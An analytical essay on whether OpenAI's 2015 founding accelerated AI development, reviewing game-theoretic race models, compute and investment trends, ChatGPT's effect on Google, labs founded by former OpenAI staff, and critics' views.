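In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team slightly ahead is only somewhat more likely to finish first. Cutting corners then helps a team less, and the race is usually safer. Luck also changes the finding about information. Unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory, two rivals who know each other's skill are safer on average than two who know only their own, because they sometimes discover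 that the gap between them is too large for racing to be worthwhile. The danger rises again if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, as they surely can with AI.

Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. They became secretive and hurried once it was clearer how to build one. AI in early 2016 was closer to the early stage of fission research, if Sutskever was right that the field still lacked key ideas.

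The risk from a newcomer also depends on how far behind the leader it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a competitor far behind gives up on risky shortcuts because they would not win it the race. A capable and hostile competitor slightly behind is more dangerous, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done.

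Adding developers can increase the danger even if none of them rushes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several independent actors decides the outcome for all. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 10% with one developer, 19% with two and 27% with three.

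Competitors may do better if they can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader will sometimes stop and wait for safety research to catch up. If the danger is low, both race, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide what their unreleased systems can do, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. The mechanism also requires both firms to take the danger seriously, which was a demanding condition in 2015, when many researchers thought the fear of AGI was silly.

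### Whether a careful newcomer slows the others

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers the strongest theoretical support for a laboratory like the one OpenAI's founders described. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they devote a larger share to speed, and beyond a certain number they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, because a catastrophe shared by all the racers cancels out of each one's decision.

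But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that "cautious public entry" can help in some environments. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that if a firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals have less reason to rush. A government-backed project that put safety before speed could have the same effect. OpenAI in 2015 resembled such a project in some ways, since it was a charity with no investors to repay. But it had not committed to going slowly, and Altman had told Musk that the mission was to create the first general AI. OpenAI came closer in its 2018 Charter, where it promised to stop competing with a careful project that was about to build AGI first, and to help it instead.

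Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less encouraging about caution by one laboratory. Gan models the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and going slower leaves more time for safety research. A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The required amount is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. This amount rises from r, or 0.25% a month, with one lab to about 8.3% with three, because each lab then ignores most of the danger it creates for the others and hopes to take the prize from them.

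| Who sets the pace | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario |
| --- | --- |
| One lab, or a common rule for all labs | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 81% |
| Three labs, one of them very cautious | 57% |

The levels mean little by themselves, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it. The comparisons are more useful. A very cautious third lab is much better than a third racer, but still slightly worse than no third lab. I would not rely heavily on that last difference, because it comes from an assumption that the labs divide a fixed amount of danger between them, so each racer counts a third of it instead of half.

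 A different assumption could easily reverse it.

A newcomer might also help by inventing safety methods that everyone can use. In the example with µ and e both at 1, where a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, its methods would have to remove more than a quarter of the remaining danger to make up for its arrival. In practice they would have to remove even more, because developers tend to go faster when the technology is safer. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up and lose between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

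Sharing the prize instead reduces enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) changes the Armstrong model so that the winner gives part of its gains to the losers, and firms therefore have less reason to skimp on safety. Firms gain most from such a deal when the race is most dangerous. OpenAI's promise to benefit everyone could have had this effect on Google, but only if Google had believed it and expected to receive a worthwhile share.

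Cooperation also carries risks. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that arranges for laboratories to share computing power and data. Because sharing would also speed up progress, the broker would charge a fee meant to cover the added risk of catastrophe.

The models give different results for open research. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes every finding at once, none can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's worry that openness would tighten the race. But the result depends on every lab doing this, and OpenAI could decide only for itself. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that two firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are alike. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too,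 so each has more to gain by reaching customers first. Shared research would tend to make their technologies more alike.

### What a lone developer might do

The Armstrong model leaves out the danger that most worried the founders. A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1 regardless of what it does with the power. Suppose a lone developer would cause no accidents but would become a tyrant with probability a, and that tyranny is as bad as a disaster. The chance of a bad outcome is then a. If a completely trustworthy second laboratory joins, with µ and e at 1, there is a disaster half the time. In half of the remaining cases, the original developer wins and may become a tyrant. The chance of a bad outcome is now 50% plus a quarter of a, which is lower than before only if a is above 67%.

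The founders would have objected that a second laboratory can help even when it doesn't win. If many AIs of similar ability keep one another in check, its existence might prevent tyranny altogether, which would make it worth having whenever a is above 50%. In a hard takeoff, though, there would be no such balance. The founders' case is also stronger if the lone developer would have been careless anyway, as Musk believed of Google. But if tyranny is only half as bad as a disaster, even certain tyranny would not justify the second laboratory in this example.

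A monopolist may be careless even without a rival. Choi and colleagues show that a lone firm releases its AI at the right time for society only if its share of the possible harm equals its share of the benefit. A firm that would bear 10% of the harm but receive half the benefit will tend to release too early. A second firm can make this worse by starting a rush. It can also cause the opposite problem, where each firm waits for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

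Competition can improve safety when customers notice safety and pay for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a shared AI model invest more in safety when they compete than when they coordinate, although competition also reduces the profits that fund this investment. The argument applies better to faulty products than to extinction, after which no customer could switch to another supplier.

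The founders' objection also applies to proposals to merge the competing projects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a single global project could spend more on safety without fear of being overtaken, but acknowledges that it might become very powerful compared with the individual countries that signed up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly notes that a national project could be misused to undermine democracy.

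### How badly the models fit 2015

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the safest of their three cases, in which nobody knows any team's skill, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. But the teams in their model know which precautions would prevent a disaster and choose whether to take them. In 2015 hardly anyone knew what precautions an AGI would need, so even a very careful developer could fail to prevent a disaster. The models in which safety knowledge builds up over time are more realistic here, but Gan's starts with AI that can already automate machine-learning engineering, which was a distant prospect when OpenAI was founded.

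The models also hold other conditions fixed when they add a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill independently, whereas OpenAI hired its research director away from Google. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and Gan gives every new lab its own supply of computing power. None of the models includes a newcomer whose success persuades outsiders to put more money into the whole field, so they would understate the effect of founding OpenAI if it did this. They also leave out the possibility that a newcomer takes the place of another laboratory that would have appeared a year later, and would overstate the effect if OpenAI did so.

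## Whether the founding sped up AI

Eleven years of evidence now bear on how much money OpenAI attracted to the field and whether somebody else would soon have taken OpenAI's place, questions that theory cannot settle. The right comparison is with a world that is the same until 2015, when Altman and Musk do not start the laboratory. In that world, Sutskever probably stays at Google, and most of the other recruits go to Google, Facebook or a university.

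"Sped up" could mean that companies spent more on AI, built capable systems sooner, faced more competitors or took less care. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a laboratory that hired ten people from Google would add a competitor without necessarily improving anyone's systems.

The answer also depends on how much of OpenAI's later history is attributed to the founding. ChatGPT came out seven years after the launch, and by then OpenAI had changed its research direction, set up a for-profit company and taken investment from Microsoft. None of that could have happened without the founding, so it counts towards the founding's total effect. But OpenAI's leaders could have chosen differently at each step, and nobody could have predicted the result in 2015.

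### The same researchers at higher prices

OpenAI and its rivals bid hard for researchers in 2015 and 2016, but in the short run this mostly moved the same people between employers. Ian Goodfellow left Google for OpenAI in 2016 and returned a year later. Musk hired Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla in June 2017, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, and that October he told a co-founder of Neuralink to recruit from OpenAI too. Higher pay may have drawn more students into the field, but OpenAI did not start the bidding, since Google and Facebook were already paying some researchers more than $750,000 a year.

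The recruiting pitch may have mattered more than the pay. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman said the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that this was so heretical at the time that it put off 99% of people and left the original thinkers. Altman was praising his own recruiting, but others also remember AGI as an embarrassing subject. DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010, so OpenAI gave ambitious researchers a second place to pursue it, and probably made the goal respectable a little earlier.

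### The bet on language models

OpenAI's largest technical contribution was training larger and larger language models before anyone knew how well this would work. The founders had not planned this. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the "credible path" was self-play, in which programs improve by competing against copies of themselves, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By December Altman reported "fast progress on language" and hoped for a good dialogue program within a year.

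Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built the first GPT using the transformer design that Google's researchers published in June 2017. That model had 117 million parameters, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every word.

OpenAI's researchers had a reason to expect this to work. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a model's average error in predicting the next word falls in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, as long as data and training time are not the limit. Ten times as many parameters therefore cuts the error by about 16%. The gain is modest but predictable, which makes it easier to approve spending millions of dollars on a single training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that about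 two thirds of the improvement in language models over the past decade came from making them larger.

Other researchers were close to the same idea. Baidu's researchers had published similar power laws in December 2017. Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020. In June 2020 it described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, though the model used only a small share of them for any one word. That paper came out a month after GPT-3's, too soon to be a response to it. But DeepMind did not publish a general language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021, and Google's PaLM followed in April 2022. Without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 might have appeared one or two years later. It could have taken longer, since GPT-3 may have prompted Google to build PaLM.

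### ChatGPT and Google's answer to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but mostly kept from the public, partly because LaMDA invented facts and could embarrass the company. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind that April and introduced its Gemini models in December.

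Google also seems to have become less cautious. In January 2023 the Times described a presentation in which Google proposed faster reviews of new AI products and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. The presentation is unusually direct evidence on whether OpenAI made its rivals careless, since most arguments about this rest on theory. However, it concerns the ordinary dangers of a chatbot, not the loss of control that worried OpenAI's founders.

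Other companies had also built chatbots by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of LaMDA's developers had left Google to start Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to everyone in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Anthropic had finished a version of its chatbot, Claude, that summer but did not release it, which it says was to avoid setting off a race. Even without ChatGPT, some company would probably have had a hit chatbot before long. But Google, the company best able to release one, had little reason to hurry, because a chatbot that gave direct answers threatened its search advertising.

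Spending on AI rose quickly after ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's new H100 chip led the 2023 surge and would have sold well without them, though surely not as well. OpenAI, which took in about $13 million in 2016, was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to Newsday (2026).

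### Laboratories founded by people who left

OpenAI increased the number of competitors most clearly through the people who left it.

| Laboratory | Launch | Founders from OpenAI | Early funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, with several colleagues | $124 million in May 2021 |
| xAI | July 2023 | Elon Musk | $6 billion in May 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | $1 billion by September 2024 |
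| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman and others | $2 billion in July 2025 |

Two of the four, Anthropic and xAI, became very large. In July 2026 Musk called Anthropic the current leader in AI. His own company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and runs the largest known AI data centre, in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that the centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Musk had backed DeepMind and OpenAI but had never started an AI company alone before xAI (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*).

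Some of these people might have started companies anyway. Dario Amodei came to OpenAI from Google Brain, and former Google employees founded Character.AI and several other firms. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together after years of building GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they knew how to train such models and agreed on what to do differently. The three later laboratories raised their money after investors had seen from ChatGPT how much a small group could be worth.

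Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it puts less pressure on other AI companies to release products. It could still increase the pressure on them to build superintelligence first.

### Whether the compute trend bends

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that the compute behind notable systems doubled every 18 months until about 2010 and every six months after that. The sharpest change therefore came before OpenAI was founded, although one might expect compute to grow faster after 2015 if OpenAI sped up the whole field.

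The same study identified a separate group of very large models beginning in late 2015, with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones. It is a coincidence that OpenAI launched at almost the same time. The group begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat a professional in October 2015, two months before OpenAI was announced. The researchers also doubted that the large models were really a separate group.

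Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with about three times as much data.

| Models | Period | Growth in compute per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times |
| The ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times |
| The ten largest at any time | from about 2018 | 4.2 times |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times |
| The ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times |
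| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5 times |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5 times |

Compute growth among the largest models slowed around 2018, when OpenAI was starting to scale up. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used far fewer chips than people could have bought, so they grew quickly until they needed special data centres. In the wider group of notable models, however, compute grew 3.2 times a year up to June 2020 and 4.1 times a year over the whole period, so growth probably sped up slightly after GPT-3. The margins of error just overlap, and Epoch AI says it cannot rule out an acceleration.

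Language models are the exception, because their training compute grew about twice as fast as that of other models from 2017 and caught up with that of the largest models of any kind around the time of GPT-3. This suggests that OpenAI changed which models people trained with large amounts of compute more than it changed how much compute they used.

The figures also give a rough estimate of OpenAI's lead. PaLM, which Google had described before ChatGPT existed, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, eight times as many. If Google's training compute grew four to five times a year, it would have needed 15 to 18 months to train a model of GPT-4's size. That would have been between July and October 2023, four to seven months after OpenAI.

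That estimate assumes Google would have kept increasing its spending at the same rate, which is the main weakness in using a smooth trend as evidence against acceleration. The cost of training the largest models grows about 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a company that spent $50 million on its largest run in 2022 would spend about $7.5 billion in 2026. Google could afford this, but its shareholders might not have accepted it without a product to sell or a rival to fear. Without ChatGPT and the boom that followed, the growth might have stopped.

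Progress also depends on more than compute. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in writing before they answer. o1 was the first reasoning model, and OpenAI hid its raw reasoning, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. DeepSeek may already have been close, in which case OpenAI brought reasoning models forward by a few months at most. Otherwise, DeepSeek needed little more than the knowledge that the method worked, and OpenAI may have sped up everyone.

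### What the founders feared and later admitted

Musk worried in April 2016 about "paving the road to hell", but that December he told colleagues at Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because the "sense of urgency is not as high". In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that these might be another reason to change course. Both times he treated a rival's speed as a reason for OpenAI to go faster, as the race models predict a worried developer will.

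In January 2018, Karpathy warned that an open but uncompetitive OpenAI might be helping Google "for free". He based this partly on Google's wealth, pointing out to Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, while Google's parent company made a profit of about $20 billion. He thought progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, and that new algorithms achieved little without them. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla as a remedy.

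Google used some of OpenAI's published work, but OpenAI gained more from Google's, since every GPT model is a transformer, a design Google introduced. Karpathy's argument is still awkward for OpenAI, which has at different times been poor and open, which helps the leader, and rich and secretive, which frightens the leader into moving faster.

Musk's public regrets were at first about control of OpenAI. *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT* (Berger, 2023) reports that in May 2023 he called himself a "huge idiot" for letting go of the company. In July 2026 he told The Economist that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he had not intended (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He added that all roads seemed to lead to acceleration, so he could be sad about it or "join the club".

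This admission carries some weight because Musk usually presents the founding as a good deed that Altman later spoiled. It is also convenient for him, because if AI speeds up no matter what anyone does, he needs no further excuse for running one of the largest AI companies. He didn't estimate how much the founding sped up AI, and he was no better placed than others to know what Google would have done without OpenAI.

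Altman has not said anything so direct. He testified in May 2026 that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (CNN's *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). He has admitted to worrying about the pace of change since ChatGPT (Fore, 2025). In August 2026 he said that OpenAI had made missteps and was slowing down to put safety before momentum (ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, 2026). These remarks are about speed in general, and are consistent with believing that Google would have gone just as fast without OpenAI.

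### The critics and Open Philanthropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, holds the harshest view. Markowitz reports in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky said he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive" on the day OpenAI launched. He and others thought that the people building AGI had begun to cooperate, most visibly at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and that OpenAI ended this cooperation by arriving as a new competitor that promised to give AI to everyone. Hassabis's anger at the launch suggests there was some goodwill to lose. But nobody has pointed to an agreement to go slowly that OpenAI broke, and Google and Facebook were competing for researchers before the conference.

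In 2017, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* gave a more careful version of the criticism, arguing that OpenAI does harm whether or not its research leads to superintelligence. If the research does, DeepMind has lost the comfortable lead that would have let it stop and check its work. If it does not, OpenAI draws money and talent away from people working directly on controlling AI.

Readers who disagreed raised two objections in the comments. DeepMind already had strong competitors at Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu before OpenAI existed. AlphaGo had also probably done more than OpenAI to start a race. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and then won 60 straight games online against top players, in a part of the world where Go matters a great deal. One commenter noted that South Korea had cited AlphaGo when it announced new spending on AI. These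 objections were fair in 2017, when OpenAI was still small, but they are weaker now because ChatGPT, the product that set off the boom, came from OpenAI rather than one of the older laboratories.

The essay was partly a response to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) agreed with some of the criticism. It had disliked OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping major breakthroughs secure might turn out to be important. It gave the money mostly to gain influence at OpenAI, where its director, Holden Karnofsky, was to use his board seat to encourage research on control and planning for future policy. Open Philanthropy thought that if powerful AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that studied only the risks.

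OpenAI had made the same argument about itself. It wrote on its 2017 mission page that "by being at the forefront of the field" it could influence the conditions under which people create AGI. But a laboratory has to advance AI to stay at the forefront, so gaining influence this way involves some acceleration. Open Philanthropy did not discuss that acceleration in its published reasons for the grant. It was also not a detached judge, because two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this at the time. The grant came 15 months after the launch, so it cannot have caused the founding, and it was small compared with the billions that followed.

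Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified about the AI race in May 2026 as Musk's only expert on the technology. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour, and he told the jury that a "winner-take-all" struggle over AGI was itself a threat to humanity, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). PC Gamer reported that he also said leaders of the laboratories, including Google DeepMind, felt they were in a race they could not leave. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that he did not show OpenAI had broken any particular promise. His testimony is good evidence that a race exists in 2026, but little evidence of who started it. Nothing in it suggests that Google would have felt free to go slowly without OpenAI, when it would still have had Facebook, Microsoft and China to worry about.

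### What the world may have gained in return

OpenAI's researchers did useful safety work, but much of it would probably have happened elsewhere. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that made the subject respectable among engineers, is a common example. Only one of its six authors, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI when it came out, and three were at Google Brain. OpenAI also worked with DeepMind to develop a method for training AI on human judgements. This made AI easier to steer, but it also made ChatGPT possible, because it could turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team within a year, after both leaders resigned.

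Brockman believed competition had improved a rival's behaviour at least once. He told Musk in 2018 that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible practice, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Laboratories can compete to look responsible as well as to be first, though Brockman was guessing at Hassabis's motives.

Earlier public attention is a more convincing gain. Most politicians had ignored advanced AI until they could try ChatGPT. Within a year of its release, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety. If Google had kept its chatbots private until they were far more capable, governments would have had less time between noticing the technology and having to control it.

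In February 2023, Altman made the related argument that it was safer for AGI to come soon and develop slowly than to come late and develop fast, partly because a long delay would leave a large stock of unused chips on which a new method could suddenly be run at full scale. The argument has some force for GPT-3, which used existing hardware, but it is harder to accept from a company that then encouraged the world to build chips and data centres as quickly as possible.

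### How large the effect might be

The compute used for the largest language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. Had it grown 3.5 times a year, it would reach its late-2026 level about two years later, and at 2.5 times a year, nearly five years later. The size of OpenAI's effect therefore depends mostly on how fast Google and the others would have increased their compute without it, which nobody can observe.

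| Measure | If OpenAI mattered little | If OpenAI mattered a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability of the best models | No change, or a few months sooner | Up to about five years sooner |
| The investment boom | About a year sooner | Four years sooner or more |
| Leading competitors | One or two more | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would all be missing |
| Care | Google releases chatbots slightly sooner | Every laboratory cuts its testing to keep up |

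These are rough judgements. The low estimates assume that Google would have kept to its trend for its own reasons, and that Character.AI, Meta or someone else would soon have shown how popular a chatbot could be. They also allow that OpenAI may have slowed progress a little at first by hiring good people away from Google, which had much larger computers. The high estimates assume that Google would have kept protecting its search business, that investors would have refused to pay for ever larger training runs, and that no other company would have forced either to change course.

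The low and high estimates both depend on strong assumptions. The low estimates are right only if Google was willing to spend billions of dollars on models it was reluctant to release. The high ones require that Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese companies would all have failed for years to act on results that researchers at Google and Baidu had already published. A speedup of one to three years for the best models requires neither assumption, but it does require that GPT-3 or ChatGPT changed some minds at Google.

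The founding's effect on how carefully companies develop AI is the hardest to estimate, because outsiders rarely see a company decide to skip a test. This effect also matters most to people who fear losing control of AI. They would value two extra years highly if laboratories used the time for safety work, but very little if a single unhurried company used it to make its models larger.
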